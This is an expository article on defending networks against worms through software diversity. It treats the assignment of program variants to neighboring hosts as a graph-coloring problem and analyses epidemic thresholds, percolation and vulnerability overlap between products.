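# Assigning software variants across network neighbors with graph coloring

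## Background: worms, software variants and colored graphs

Software diversity is a defense against attacks that spread from computer to computer. Different machines run different versions of a program, so an attack written for one version fails on the others. Since 2004, researchers have treated the choice of which machine runs which version as a problem in graph coloring, which assigns different colors to neighboring points of a network. Each color stands for a program version, and the aim is to minimize the number of neighbors a spreading attack can infect. The problem is interesting only because there are too few versions to give every machine its own.

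The attack is usually a worm, which Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003) define in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* as a program that propagates itself across a network by exploiting security or policy flaws in widely used services. In their usage, a virus infects files that do not move by themselves, so it needs a user to act and tends to spread more slowly. The fastest worms start running on a new host as soon as they find a vulnerable service and deliver an exploit, the part of the attack that works against one particular flaw.

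An exploit that works on one copy of a program will generally work on every identical copy it can reach. In 2001, the Code Red worm attacked Microsoft's IIS web server and compromised about 360,000 machines in roughly 12 hours. These were a small fraction of the estimated 10 million machines running IIS, but Weaver and colleagues cite evidence that they may have been essentially all the vulnerable machines exposed to the public internet.

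### The 1997 case for diversity

In 1997 Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley argued in *Building Diverse Computer Systems* that computing had overlooked the security value of variety. They granted that uniformity makes machines behave consistently, software easier to move between them, and debugging and maintenance simpler. But it also means that an attack script developed on one machine is likely to work on thousands of others. If attackers had to tailor every intrusion to a particular machine, each attack would take much more effort, and only sites with valuable information would be worth attacking. The Morris worm of 1988 was a precedent, since analysts noticed in 1989 that only a few types of machine had been vulnerable to it.

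Forrest and colleagues' remedy was to "avoid unnecessary consistency". A programming language specifies what a program must do but leaves many details open, such as where its data sit in memory, and compilers usually settle those details the same way every time. Forrest and colleagues modified a compiler to settle one of them at random. They wanted to disrupt buffer overflow attacks, in which an attacker feeds a program more input than it has reserved space for, and the surplus overwrites the address to which the running function will return. To hit that address, the attacker must know how far it lies from the start of the buffer. The modified compiler added a random amount of padding, between 8 and 64 bytes, to each larger block of this memory, which disrupted a published attack on the Linux printing program lpr. They tested only this attack, so the result shows that the method can work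 but not how well it works in general.

Two programs are variants if they do the same job but are not both vulnerable to the same attack. A randomizing compiler can generate variants, or separate developers can write them, as with two different operating systems. A population that runs only one variant is a monoculture. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer thought Forrest was probably the first to apply that word to computers. *CyberInsecurity* (2003), a report by seven security specialists including Geer, criticized Microsoft's dominance of desktop computers for creating a monoculture.

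### The 2004 proposal

Work in this tradition introduced diversity one system at a time. O'Donnell and Sethu (2004), in *On achieving software diversity for improved network security using distributed coloring algorithms*, instead asked how to use existing variants more effectively across a whole network. Their goal was to stop a malicious node from using a single attack to compromise its neighbors and, through them, everyone else. They offered several algorithms that hosts could use to decide among themselves which variant each would run. This assignment matters because, as O'Donnell points out in the doctoral dissertation *Security through network-wide diversity assignment*, business and technical reasons limit the number of equivalent yet distinct packages.

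### Graphs and colorings

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. In an interaction graph, the nodes are machines such as hosts or routers, and an edge joins two machines if an infection could pass between them. The degree of a node is the number of its neighbors.

A coloring assigns one of *k* colors to each node, and here each color is a software variant. The coloring is proper if the two ends of every edge have different colors. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest *k* that allows a proper coloring. If no node has more than *d* neighbors, *d* + 1 colors always suffice, because we can color the nodes one at a time, and at most *d* colors appear among a node's neighbors, which leaves at least one free. Many graphs need far fewer. A hub with a thousand neighbors needs only two colors if those neighbors have no other connections, but three hosts that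 are all connected to one another need three, and ten such hosts need ten.

When there are too few variants for a proper coloring, some edges have the same variant at both ends. A worm can cross these same-variant edges with one exploit. A same-variant component is a maximal set of nodes connected through same-variant edges, so a node whose neighbors all run other variants is a component by itself. The size of the component where a worm starts is the maximum number of nodes it can reach with one exploit.

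### Six hosts, two variants

Suppose six hosts form a ring, each with an edge to the host on either side, and two variants, A and B, are available. The worm starts on one host and carries an exploit for that host's variant. The table lists five assignments, each written in order around the ring.

| Assignment | Same-variant edges (of 6) | Largest same-variant component |
|---|---|---|
| A A A A A A | 6 | 6 |
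| A A A B B B | 4 | 3 |
| A A A B A B | 2 | 3 |
| A A B B A B | 2 | 2 |
| A B A B A B | 0 | 1 |

The worm reaches all six hosts when they run a single variant. The second row uses both variants in equal numbers but groups matching hosts together, so the worm still infects three hosts wherever it starts. Alternating the variants, with three hosts still running each, gives a proper coloring, and the worm never spreads beyond its first host.

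In the intermediate rows, the number of same-variant edges does not determine a worm's reach. The third row has half as many of these edges as the second, but its largest component still has size three, although fewer starting points lead into it. The third and fourth rows have the same number of same-variant edges but different worst cases.

The gap can be much wider in larger networks. For example, 100 hosts that run A could form a chain, while 100 hosts that run B have no edges among themselves but each connect to every A host. Only the 99 edges in the chain join hosts with the same variant. They are just under 1% of the graph's 10,099 edges, yet they connect half the network into one component. If 99 same-variant edges formed separate pairs in another network, a worm could infect at most two hosts. Garcia-Lebron, Myers and colleagues (2018) make this point against relying on the share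 of same-variant edges in *Node Diversification in Complex Networks by Decentralized Coloring*, and they also report the size of the largest component.

Mathematicians treat the two aims as separate problems. Wood (2018), in *Defective and Clustered Graph Colouring*, distinguishes colorings in which each node has few neighbors of its own color from colorings in which every single-color component is small. Small components imply few same-color neighbors, but the converse is false. In a long chain of one color, each node has at most two same-color neighbors, but the component is the whole chain. The second aim can require more colors. For planar graphs, those that can be drawn on paper without crossing edges, three colors are enough to keep the number of same-color neighbors below a fixed bound. Keeping component size below a fixed bound can take four, which is enough to give every planar graph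 a proper coloring.

### The epidemic threshold

Component size measures how far a worm can spread if infected hosts are never cleaned. In practice, administrators clean machines, which may then be reinfected. In the usual model of this process, each host is either susceptible or infected. In each time step, an infected host infects each susceptible neighbor with probability β and recovers with probability δ. The infection sustains itself if the ratio β/δ is above a value called the epidemic threshold, and dies out if it is below.

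To calculate it, write the graph as an adjacency matrix *A*, a square table with a 1 wherever the row's host and the column's host are neighbors and a 0 elsewhere. Let the vector *p* list each host's probability of infection. While these probabilities are small, one time step turns *p* into approximately

(1 − δ)*p* + β*Ap*.

The first term is infection that has not yet recovered, and the second is new infection arriving from neighbors. An eigenvalue of *A* is a number λ for which some nonzero vector *x* satisfies *Ax* = λ*x*, so replacing each host's entry in *x* with the sum of its neighbors' entries multiplies the whole vector by λ. The fastest-growing pattern of infection changes by a factor of 1 − δ + βλ₁ per step, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. It shrinks exactly when β/δ is below 1/λ₁, which is the standard formula for the threshold.

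If every host on the ring has the entry 1, the entries of each host's neighbors sum to 2, so λ₁ is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. For a worm confined to three hosts in a row, summing the neighbors' entries turns 1, √2, 1 into √2, 2, √2, so λ₁ is √2 and the threshold rises to about 0.71. By the formula, a worm with a β/δ of 0.6 would therefore persist in the monoculture and die out under the badly placed assignment. On an isolated host λ₁ is 0, and no infection rate is high enough for the worm to persist.

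Splitting a network in this way can never lower the threshold. Hoang and Nguyen (2026), in *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks*, prove that a community taken by itself has a threshold at least as high as that of the whole network. They pad the community's leading eigenvector with zeros for all other hosts, which gives a lower bound on the largest eigenvalue of the full matrix. The proof uses no property specific to communities, so it also applies to a same-variant component.

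The threshold depends more on the number of same-variant neighbors than on component size. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) uses Gershgorin's theorem to show that the largest eigenvalue is never greater than the largest degree. If no host has more than two neighbors with its own variant, the threshold is therefore at least 0.5, even in a component of a thousand hosts. Such an assignment would work well against a slow worm if infected hosts are cleaned promptly, but poorly against a fast worm that nobody removes.

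The formula is an approximation because it treats the states of neighboring hosts as independent, when infected hosts actually cluster. Cantwell and Moore (2025), in *Threshold and quasi-stationary distribution for the SIS model on networks*, tested it on large random graphs in which every node has three neighbors. The formula gives a threshold of 1/3, but they estimated the true value from simulations at about 0.545. Underestimating the threshold is a cautious error, but the gap on these graphs is large enough that a gain in 1/λ₁ is better evidence about which of two assignments is safer than about whether a given worm will survive.

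### Percolation

Percolation theory, from physics, offers a second way to think about spread. Suppose each pipe in a grid is open or blocked at random. When few pipes are open, water poured in at one point wets a small patch. As the share of open pipes grows, the patches merge. Many networks have a fairly sharp percolation threshold, beyond which one connected group spans much of the graph. The same is true when nodes, rather than edges, are open or blocked.

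A worm's spread can be modeled by opening edges of the network at random, and the model fits best when each host can be infected only once. Each edge is open with its transmission probability, which is the chance that an infected host infects the neighbor at the other end. The worm infects every host that a path of open edges connects to its starting point. Giving neighbors different variants blocks the edge between them for a worm with only one exploit, because its transmission probability there is zero.

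Percolation also shows that the eigenvalue test can wrongly predict an epidemic. On a very long ring with a transmission probability of 0.9, an infection spreads an average of nine hosts in each direction before it meets a blocked edge, so it infects about 19 hosts whether the ring has a thousand hosts or a million. Yet λ₁ is 2, and 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, well above the test's epidemic threshold of 1. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* uses the ring as an example of a graph on which a one-time infection has no sharp threshold below a transmission probability of 1.

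### Three assumptions

All of this supposes that the worm moves only along edges, that it carries one exploit, and that the variants share no flaws.

Some worms, which Weaver and colleagues call topological, follow edges by searching the infected machine for the addresses of others. The Morris worm searched host files, and email worms search address books. Code Red instead tried internet addresses at random. For such a worm, every reachable host is a neighbor of every other, so all the hosts running one variant form a single component. Having several variants still limits the damage, but it no longer matters which host runs which variant.

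A worm can carry more than one exploit if the attacker makes the effort, which can be modest. The maker of the Slapper worm put a new exploit into the source code of an earlier worm, Scalper. On the alternating ring, a worm with exploits for both A and B would again reach all six hosts.

Whether variants share flaws depends on how they were made. Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that many exploitable holes are part of a program's behavior as its language defines it, and randomizing the compiler leaves such a hole in every copy. Writing the variants separately may avoid this, but it can produce worse programs. In simulations, *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) found that diversity does not always improve the security of a network as a whole, because much depends on the quality of the variants.

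## Deciding which links and which differences between programs count

A coloring algorithm takes its graph and colors as given, so someone has to derive both from a real network. An error in either can make an assignment look safer than it is. If the graph omits a link that a worm can use, the algorithm may put the same variant at both ends. If two supposed variants share a flaw, a worm can use it to cross edges that the coloring treats as blocked.

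### Which links a worm can use

The same computers form different graphs for different worms. *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* (Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues, 2004) compares two graphs of machines, based on internet addresses and on shared administrator accounts, and two graphs of e-mail users. *Mitigating Malicious Packets Attack via Vulnerability-aware Heterogeneous Network Devices Assignment* (Ai, Chen and colleagues) studies routers and switches. In its attack, a crafted packet overflows a buffer in one device, and the device relays the packet to its neighbors before it stops responding. The table compares these graphs with two others that a defender might draw.

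| Graph | An edge joins | Worm or virus it describes |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail contacts | a user and the people in their address book, or users who recently exchanged messages | one that mails itself to addresses it finds, such as ILoveYou or Klez |
| Administrator accounts | two machines on which the same user has administrator rights | one that copies itself from disk to disk, such as Bugbear |
| Router adjacency | two routers or switches with a direct link | one that travels in packets the devices relay |
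| Radio range | two devices close enough to receive each other's signals | one that spreads over a short-range wireless link |
| Permitted connections | two machines whose traffic the firewall lets through | one that attacks a network service at any address it can reach, such as SQLSlammer |

Even two graphs of e-mail can differ greatly. Balthrop and colleagues estimated that to prevent an epidemic, a defender would have to immunize about the best-connected 10% of users in a graph of address books at a large university, but about 87% in a graph of messages exchanged in a corporate department. A network that stays connected after losing most of its hubs has many alternative routes, so a few variants will probably do less to break it up.

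Some of these edges have a direction. *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses* (Newman, Forrest and Balthrop, 2002) treats address books as a directed network, because one person may have another's address without the reverse being true. Firewalls can let one machine open a connection to another but not the other way round. Ignoring direction is a cautious simplification, because different variants at the two ends block an exploit both ways. However, a same-variant component found this way may include hosts that the worm could never reach from its starting point.

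Firewalls remove edges from the graph. Suppose 100 machines can all reach one another, giving 4,950 edges. A firewall that splits them into two groups of 50 and permits one connection between the groups leaves 2,451. If each group runs four variants in nearly equal numbers, a worm with one exploit infects 12 or 13 machines in the group where it starts. Which machine gets which variant matters only at the two ends of the permitted connection. If those two machines run the same variant, the worm can spread to the other group and infect about twice as many machines.

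A worm may also spread through more than one graph. Nimda attacked web servers at random addresses and copied itself between disks, so coloring only the graph of administrator accounts would not have contained it. Stopping both routes requires including both sets of edges, which may increase the number of variants that a proper coloring needs and never reduces it.

Balthrop and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that attackers can rewrite a virus to spread over a different network. They therefore proposed throttling, a defense that does not depend on the graph. It limits how many new connections a machine can make in a given time. Normal traffic rarely reaches more than one new web server per second, while the Nimda worm tried about 400 new machines per second, so a limit of one per second would slow it by a factor of about 400. Assigning variants based on which machines are neighbors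 is more dependable where cables, radio range or firewall rules restrict the worm than where the edges only record where one worm looked for addresses.

### When every host can reach every other

For a worm like Code Red, which can address any host directly, the graph is complete and only each variant's share of the hosts matters. Write *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on for these shares. A worm with an exploit for variant *i* infects the share *s*ᵢ. If it starts on a random host and carries an exploit for that host's variant, the expected share infected is

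*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ².

With four equally common variants, this comes to 25%. If one variant runs on 70% of hosts and three others on 10% each, it rises to 52%, and an attacker who targets the most common variant gets 70%.

Diversity also raises the epidemic threshold here. In a complete graph of *m* hosts, each host has *m* − 1 neighbors, so the largest eigenvalue λ₁ is *m* − 1. Dividing 1,000 hosts equally among four variants reduces λ₁ from 999 to 249 and makes the threshold about four times as high. Randomly assigning each variant to 250 hosts achieves this gain, so a coloring algorithm cannot improve on it.

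### When two versions are one variant

New versions of a program usually keep much of the old code and many of its flaws, so a network's apparent diversity can depend heavily on how a defender counts versions. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (2013) calculated the diversity of desktop operating systems in June 2013. The market was as diverse as one with 1.386 equally common systems if all versions of a system counted as one, and 3.971 if every version counted as unrelated. The paper places the true value between the two, possibly much closer to the lower one, because the versions share millions of lines of code.

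Public vulnerability records offer a way to estimate the overlap for each pair of products. Each known flaw receives an identifier in a list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds details to these entries, including lists of affected products. Garcia and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, used such records to study 11 operating systems. Li, Feng and Hankin (2018), in *Improving ICS Cyber Resilience through Optimal Diversification of Network Resources*, turned them into a measure for assigning products to hosts. If *V*ₓ is the set of flaws recorded for product *x*, the similarity of two products is

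sim(*x*, *y*) = |*V*ₓ ∩ *V*ᵧ| / |*V*ₓ ∪ *V*ᵧ|.

The similarity of two products is the number of flaws found in both divided by the number found in at least one. Records from 1999 to 2016 list 572 flaws for Windows 8.1 and 453 for Windows 10, and 421 flaws affect both. That makes 572 + 453 − 421 = 604 flaws in total, so the similarity is 421/604, or about 0.70. For Ubuntu 14.04 and Debian 8.0, two Linux systems from different suppliers, it is 195/936, or about 0.21. The browsers Chrome and Firefox share only 15 of 3,148 flaws, which gives 0.005.

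Two products can score low even if they share code. Li and colleagues cite the score of zero for Windows XP and Windows 10 as a reason to use up-to-date products. But Microsoft ended general support for XP in 2014, a year before it released Windows 10, so few reports from the period would have listed both, even if the two systems contained the same faulty code. In a later version of the work, *Scalable Approach to Enhancing ICS Resilience by Network Diversity* (2020), Li and colleagues acknowledge that the measure assumes past flaws are a good guide to future ones.

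The formula also gives one number for both directions, although the risk may differ between them. A worm on a Windows 10 host has an exploit for one of that system's 453 flaws. If each flaw is equally likely, the chance that the exploit also works on Windows 8.1 is 421/453, or 0.93. In the other direction it is 421/572, or 0.74. Ai and colleagues calculate overlap this way, dividing by the number of flaws in the variant infected first. Both results exceed the symmetric score of 0.70, which can never be higher than either because its denominator includes the flaws of both products. The one-directional figure is better for estimating whether a worm will cross an edge.

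### Different vendors with the same flaw

Buying programs from different vendors makes shared flaws less likely but does not rule them out. Neti, Somayaji and Locasto, in *Software diversity* (2012), trace most shared vulnerabilities to common code or shared specifications. For example, *Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs* (2025) describes a flaw in the image-decoding library libwebp that let attackers run their own code and affected both Chrome and Firefox. The two browsers' similarity of 0.005 made any particular flaw unlikely to affect both, but a worm can spread between them through a single shared flaw.

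Li and colleagues use CVE-2016-7153 as their example of a database entry. This flaw affected six browsers because of a shared specification, and it arose from the way the HTTP/2 web protocol interacts with the rules for sending data. It exposed data but did not let an attacker alter anything, so a worm could not have used it to spread. Counting every recorded flaw equally therefore includes some that do not matter for spread, and a defender would do better to count only flaws that let an attacker run code from another machine.

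Independent development does not remove the problem either. In the 1980s, engineers tried to make systems more reliable by having several teams write the same program and choosing each result by a vote among the versions. Neti (2012) recounts in *Towards a Theory of Software Diversity for Security* that experiments found the versions considerably more alike than expected, which cast doubt on the assumption that they would fail independently.

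Still, most recorded flaws affect only one vendor. In *Beyond Smart Homes*, Rezaei, Bayhan and colleagues (2026) examined 14,696 flaws in internet-connected devices and related software and found that 550, just under 4%, affected more than one vendor. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) describes an earlier study of about 6,000 vulnerabilities published in 2007, which concluded that the existing variety of off-the-shelf products helps in building systems that tolerate attacks.

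Rezaei and colleagues also compared the kinds of weakness in different products, leaving out flaws that affected several vendors. They scored similarity on a scale where 1 means identical proportions of each kind. The median was 0.17 for different types of product from one vendor and 0.10 for the same type from different vendors, while unrelated products scored near zero. So a router and a camera from one company tend to have more similar weaknesses than two cameras from different companies. The scores compare the kinds of mistake that developers make, so they don't measure the chance that one exploit works on both products.

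Widely used components can have a much greater reach than the 4% suggests. *What Is Under the Hood?* (2026) studied known vulnerabilities in the packages that construction software depends on. The twenty most widely shared families of affected packages reached 95.2% of the affected code repositories. A list of variants should therefore record the libraries inside each product as well as its vendor.

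### One flaw can open many edges

If an exploit works on two products at one edge, it will generally work on both at the next edge between them. Using similarity as an independent transmission probability on each edge can therefore underestimate a worm's chance of reaching a target host. Li and colleagues use similarity this way in an example with eight hosts and two products whose similarity is 0.5, and they calculate a chance of about 0.125 (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). For a worm with one exploit, on a route that alternates between the products, the chance is closer to 0.5.

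Ai and colleagues avoid this error by first choosing a flaw from the variant on the starting host. They then find every variant that contains that flaw and count the hosts that the worm can reach through those variants. Averaging over flaws and starting hosts gives the expected share of the network infected.

In their example, five devices run three variants, two of which, A and B, have the same flaw. The attack starts at device 1, and every route from devices 1 and 2 to devices 4 and 5 passes through device 3. Both assignments below give neighbors different variants.

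| Device 1 | Device 2 | Device 3 | Device 4 | Device 5 | Devices infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | B | C | 4 |
| A | B | C | A | B | 2 |

Putting C on device 3 protects the two devices beyond it, although they run vulnerable variants.

A table that counts the flaws shared by each pair of variants does not always show whether a flaw is common to more than two. Suppose variants A, B and C have ten flaws each, and every pair has two in common. If the same two flaws occur in all three, a worm that exploits one of A's flaws has a 20% chance of being able to infect every variant. If each pair shares a different two flaws, no single exploit works on all three. The table is identical in both cases, so the defender should also keep the underlying list of flaws.

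Temizkan, Park and Saydam (2017), in *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security*, search for the distribution of software that best protects the network, given that different products may share vulnerabilities. They then simulate a virus with the usual epidemic model and calculate the threshold.

The six-host ring shows how shared flaws affect that threshold. If A and B share a flaw, they act as a single color against a worm that exploits it, and the worm can spread all the way around A B A B A B. For this worm, λ₁ is 2 and the threshold is 0.5, just as in a monoculture. If a third variant, C, lacks the flaw, the assignment A B C A B C leaves the vulnerable hosts in two separate pairs, for which λ₁ is 1 and the threshold is 1. The assignment A C B C A C leaves no vulnerable hosts next to each other, so the worm cannot spread.

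### Measuring diversity by flaws

Neti and colleagues use a bipartite graph with two kinds of node, hosts and vulnerabilities. Edges join each host to the vulnerabilities in its software, and no edge joins two nodes of the same kind. The graph does not represent the software itself. They assume that every host is equally valuable and has the same number of vulnerabilities, *k*, and that each vulnerability is equally hard to find and gives the attacker complete control.

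If there are *n* hosts, the graph has *kn* edges. Let *p*ᵢ be the fraction that end at vulnerability *i*. The diversity number is

*N*ₐ = (*p*₁ᵃ + *p*₂ᵃ + … + *p*ₘᵃ)^(1/(1 − *a*)),

where *m* is the number of vulnerabilities. Its logarithm is the Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly the edges are spread. As *a* approaches 1, this becomes the more familiar Shannon entropy. Higher values of *a* give more weight to widespread vulnerabilities. *N*₀ simply counts the vulnerabilities present, while *N*∞ depends only on the most common one and equals 1 divided by the largest *p*ᵢ.

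Suppose six hosts have two vulnerabilities each. All six might run variant A, or three might run A and three might run variant B. A and B may have no vulnerabilities in common, or each may have one of its own and share another that comes from a common library.

| Assignment | *p*ᵢ | *N*₀ | *N*₁ | *N*₂ | *N*∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All run A | 1/2, 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A and B, common library | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 3 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 2 |
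| A and B, nothing in common | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The network with the common library looks more diverse than the monoculture under *N*₀ or *N*₁. The two are equal under *N*∞, because one exploit can compromise all six hosts in either network. *N*∞ is therefore the most useful version against an attacker who can choose which flaw to look for.

Neti and colleagues applied the formula to market shares from 2011, when Windows ran on 91% of desktop computers. They gave each host one of three operating systems and one of three browsers, and treated each product as a single vulnerability. *N*₀ is 6, but *N*₂ is about 3.2. If the operating systems had equal shares, *N*₂ would rise to about 5.4.

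The measure ignores the edges between hosts, so A A A B B B and A B A B A B get the same score on the ring, although only the second confines a worm to its first host. It suits a complete graph much better, because a worm there can reach every host. If each host has one vulnerability and no two variants share a vulnerability, 1/*N*₂ is then exactly the expected fraction of hosts infected.

### The inputs to an assignment

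Someone preparing an assignment now has a graph, a list of variants and a table of how much each pair of variants has in common. The table below uses Li and colleagues' counts for four operating systems. Each entry is the fraction of the infected system's recorded flaws that also affect its neighbor.

| Infected host runs | Windows 8.1 | Windows 10 | Ubuntu 14.04 | Debian 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
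| Windows 8.1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Windows 10 | 0.93 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ubuntu 14.04 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Debian 8.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 1 |

The zeros apply only to the operating systems. A Windows host and an Ubuntu host may run the same browser or database, and a worm could spread through that program. Li and colleagues therefore give each host a separate label for every service it runs and compare neighbors service by service.

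Keeping such a table current has become harder. *VulCPE* (2025) found that 93.55% of about 245,000 NVD entries contained at least one valid product name, but an entry with a valid name can still omit other affected products. If it omits one of two products that share a flaw, the flaw counts as a difference between them. NIST (2026), which runs the database, used to aim to add details such as product lists to every entry. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and since April 15, 2026, NIST has given priority to the flaws with the greatest potential for widespread impact. Many of the others may never receive a product list from NIST.

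Some central planning methods can use the overlap figures directly. An algorithm that accepts only separate colors needs an overlap cutoff above which two products count as one variant. A cutoff of 0.5 merges the two Windows versions, reducing the four variants to three. A cutoff of 0.3 also merges Ubuntu and Debian, leaving two.

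## Random placement and how many variants it needs

The simplest way to place variants is for each host to pick one at random, regardless of what its neighbors run. An algorithm that uses the network's structure is worth the extra effort only if it does better than random placement.

If each host randomly draws one of *k* equally likely variants, the two hosts joined by an edge have the same variant with probability 1/*k*. Four variants therefore leave about a quarter of the edges open to a worm with one exploit, and ten leave about a tenth. This holds for every graph because the hosts draw their variants without regard to the edges. In a large network, the number of same-variant edges is rarely far from the average. With 5,451 edges and ten variants, the average is 545 and the standard deviation is about 22.

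Chance matters more in a small network. On the six-host ring, random placement of two variants has 64 equally likely outcomes. Only two alternate the variants perfectly, and another two give every host the same variant. The largest same-variant component averages 3.3 hosts, slightly worse than the 3 hosts in the badly placed assignment A A A B B B.

If the variants are not equally common, the two ends of an edge both get variant *i* with probability *s*ᵢ², where *s*ᵢ is the variant's share of hosts. The expected share of same-variant edges is the sum of these squares, which also gave a worm's expected damage in a complete graph. Suppose one variant runs on 80% of hosts and four others on 5% each. The sum is 0.64 + 4 × 0.0025 = 0.65, so almost two thirds of the edges stay open, about the same as with 1.5 equally common variants. Splitting the remaining 20% among more variants would hardly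 help, because the dominant variant contributes 0.64 by itself. Cutting its share to 60% and giving the other four 10% each would lower the sum to 0.40.

Variant shares can be this uneven in real networks. *Would Diversity Really Increase the Robustness of the Routing Infrastructure* (Caballero, Kampouris and colleagues, 2007) examined a large internet provider whose routers ran eight implementations, two of which accounted for over 90% of the routers. If variants were assigned at random in those proportions, at least 40% of edges would connect routers running the same variant, compared with 12.5% if all eight were equally common.

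### When a large component survives

With *k* variants placed at random, the hosts that run any one variant are a random sample of 1/*k* of the network. How far a worm can spread depends on how many of these hosts remain connected through one another. This is a percolation problem in which each node is open with probability 1/*k*.

Suppose the worm has just crossed an edge to a new host. It is more likely to have arrived at a well-connected host than at a poorly connected one, because a host with ten edges offers ten ways in. The average degree of a host reached in this way is the mean squared degree divided by the mean degree. One of its edges is the one the worm came through, so the number of further neighbors averages

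*b* = (mean squared degree / mean degree) − 1.

Each of those neighbors runs the worm's variant with probability 1/*k*, so each infected host infects *b*/*k* others on average. If *b*/*k* is above 1, the infection can spread to a substantial part of the variant's hosts; otherwise, it dies out after a few steps. The large component therefore disappears once *k* reaches *b*.

Janson (2008), in *On percolation in random graphs with given vertex degrees*, proves that this threshold is exact for very large graphs whose nodes have given degrees but are otherwise connected at random. The threshold is the same whether edges or nodes are opened at random, since both reduce the average number of new infections in the same proportion. So if a worm crosses a same-variant edge only with probability *T*, the number of variants needed falls from *b* to about *Tb*.

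Garcia-Lebron and colleagues tested their coloring method on networks including a random graph of 1,000 nodes, where each pair has an edge with probability 0.015. The degrees approximately follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of about 15, so the mean squared degree is about 15² + 15 = 240. This gives *b* = 240/15 − 1 = 15, so random placement needs about 15 variants. Janson's formula for the size of the large component gives the following values for a very large graph of this kind.

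| Variants | Same-variant neighbors per host | Share of a variant's hosts in its large component | Share of all hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 3 | 5 | 99% | 33% |
| 5 | 3 | 94% | 19% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 58% | 5.8% |
| 12 | 1.25 | 37% | 3.1% |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With five variants or fewer, a worm that starts in the large component reaches nearly every host that runs its variant. The variant's share of hosts limits the damage, as in a complete graph, and the gaps between those hosts reduce it almost no further. The gaps start to make a difference at around ten variants, by which point hosts that take their neighbors into account can avoid nearly all same-variant edges on this network.

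The zeros in the last row apply only in the limit of an infinitely large network. Van der Hofstad (2025), in *Percolation on random graphs*, explains that a finite graph has no sharp threshold. If the degrees are not too uneven, the largest component at the threshold grows roughly as the number of nodes to the power 2/3. In a network of 1,000 hosts with 15 variants, each variant runs on about 67 hosts, and around 16 of them could still form a connected component. With a million hosts, that component would contain around 1,600 of a variant's 67,000 hosts. A small network therefore needs somewhat more than *b* variants to keep every component very small.

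Garcia-Lebron and colleagues also used a network of e-mail contacts at a Spanish university, with 1,133 users and an average of 9.62 contacts each. The degrees roughly follow an exponential distribution, for which the mean of the squares is twice the square of the mean. That gives *b* = 2 × 9.62 − 1, or about 18. Using their fitted curve's scale of 9.2 instead gives about 17. The e-mail network thus needs more variants than the random graph, although its users have about a third fewer neighbors on average, because the contacts are less evenly distributed.

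### A measured case with unequal shares

When variants have different shares, the test applies to each one separately. The hosts running a variant form a large connected component if the variant's share of hosts is above 1/*b*, which is 6.7% for *b* = 15. In the example with one 80% variant and four 5% variants, the hosts running each 5% variant break up into small groups, while nearly all the hosts running the 80% variant stay connected.

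Wang, González and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding the spreading patterns of mobile phone viruses*, measured such a limit on a real network. They simulated a virus that sends itself by multimedia message to every number in an infected phone's address book. They approximated the address book with the numbers a user had contacted in a month, taken from a phone company's billing records. The virus could infect only phones with one operating system, and they varied that system's market share. A large component appeared only above a share of 9.5%, so preventing one would require at least 11 equally common operating systems.

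A calculation from the degree distribution agreed reasonably well with the simulated spread. Wang and colleagues attribute the small, systematic difference to correlations in the call network that the calculation ignores. At the time, the most common smartphone system ran on only about 3% of all phones, which they give as the reason no major outbreak had yet occurred.

They also simulated a virus that spreads over Bluetooth to phones within ten meters. A low market share did not stop it from eventually reaching every vulnerable phone, because people move around and each phone sooner or later comes close to an infected one. With a 30% share, the virus infected 85% of vulnerable phones within a few hours, and with a 1% share it took several months to reach them all. When a network's edges keep changing, random placement slows the virus and leaves more time for a cure, but does not confine it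 to part of the network.

### Networks with hubs

Squaring the degrees gives hubs a lot of weight. Garcia-Lebron and colleagues' third network has a heavy-tailed degree distribution, in which the number of nodes with degree *d* falls off as *d* to the power −2.5, starting from a minimum degree of 5. If the largest degree is *K*, *b* is about √(5*K*) − 1. Random placement would need about 21 variants if the largest hub had 100 neighbors, 70 if it had 1,000, and 223 if it had 10,000.

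Larger networks of this type have larger hubs, so they need more variants. Janson's threshold is zero if the mean squared degree is infinite in the limit, so no fixed number of variants is enough as the network grows. *Percolation on random graphs with a fixed degree sequence* (2016) proves a similar result under more general conditions, and finds that the total number of edges at high-degree nodes matters more than how those edges are distributed among the nodes. For example, one hub joined to half of *n* nodes has the same effect as *n*/(2 log *n*) nodes of degree log *n*.

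The number of variants needed can grow slowly, however. Van der Hofstad describes a model with at most one edge between any two nodes, in which the threshold for this distribution shrinks in proportion to the network's size to the power −1/4. By that rule, a network 10,000 times as large needs ten times as many variants.

Protecting the hubs by other means reduces the number of variants needed. Janson's theorem also covers cases where the chance that a node is open depends on its degree, so it can describe a network whose best-connected hosts are immune. In the example with a largest degree of 10,000, about 1.1% of hosts have more than 100 neighbors. If the worm cannot infect any of these, the number of variants needed falls from 223 to about 17. The defender then has to know which hosts are hubs, but still not which hosts are connected to each other.

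### Where the formula goes wrong

The derivation treats every neighbor the worm reaches as a new one, which is a good approximation only if the network has few short loops. On a large square grid each node has four neighbors, so *b* is 3 and the formula gives three variants. But many paths on a grid lead back to the same nodes, and a large component appears only when about 59% of nodes are open, so two variants, each on half the nodes, are enough.

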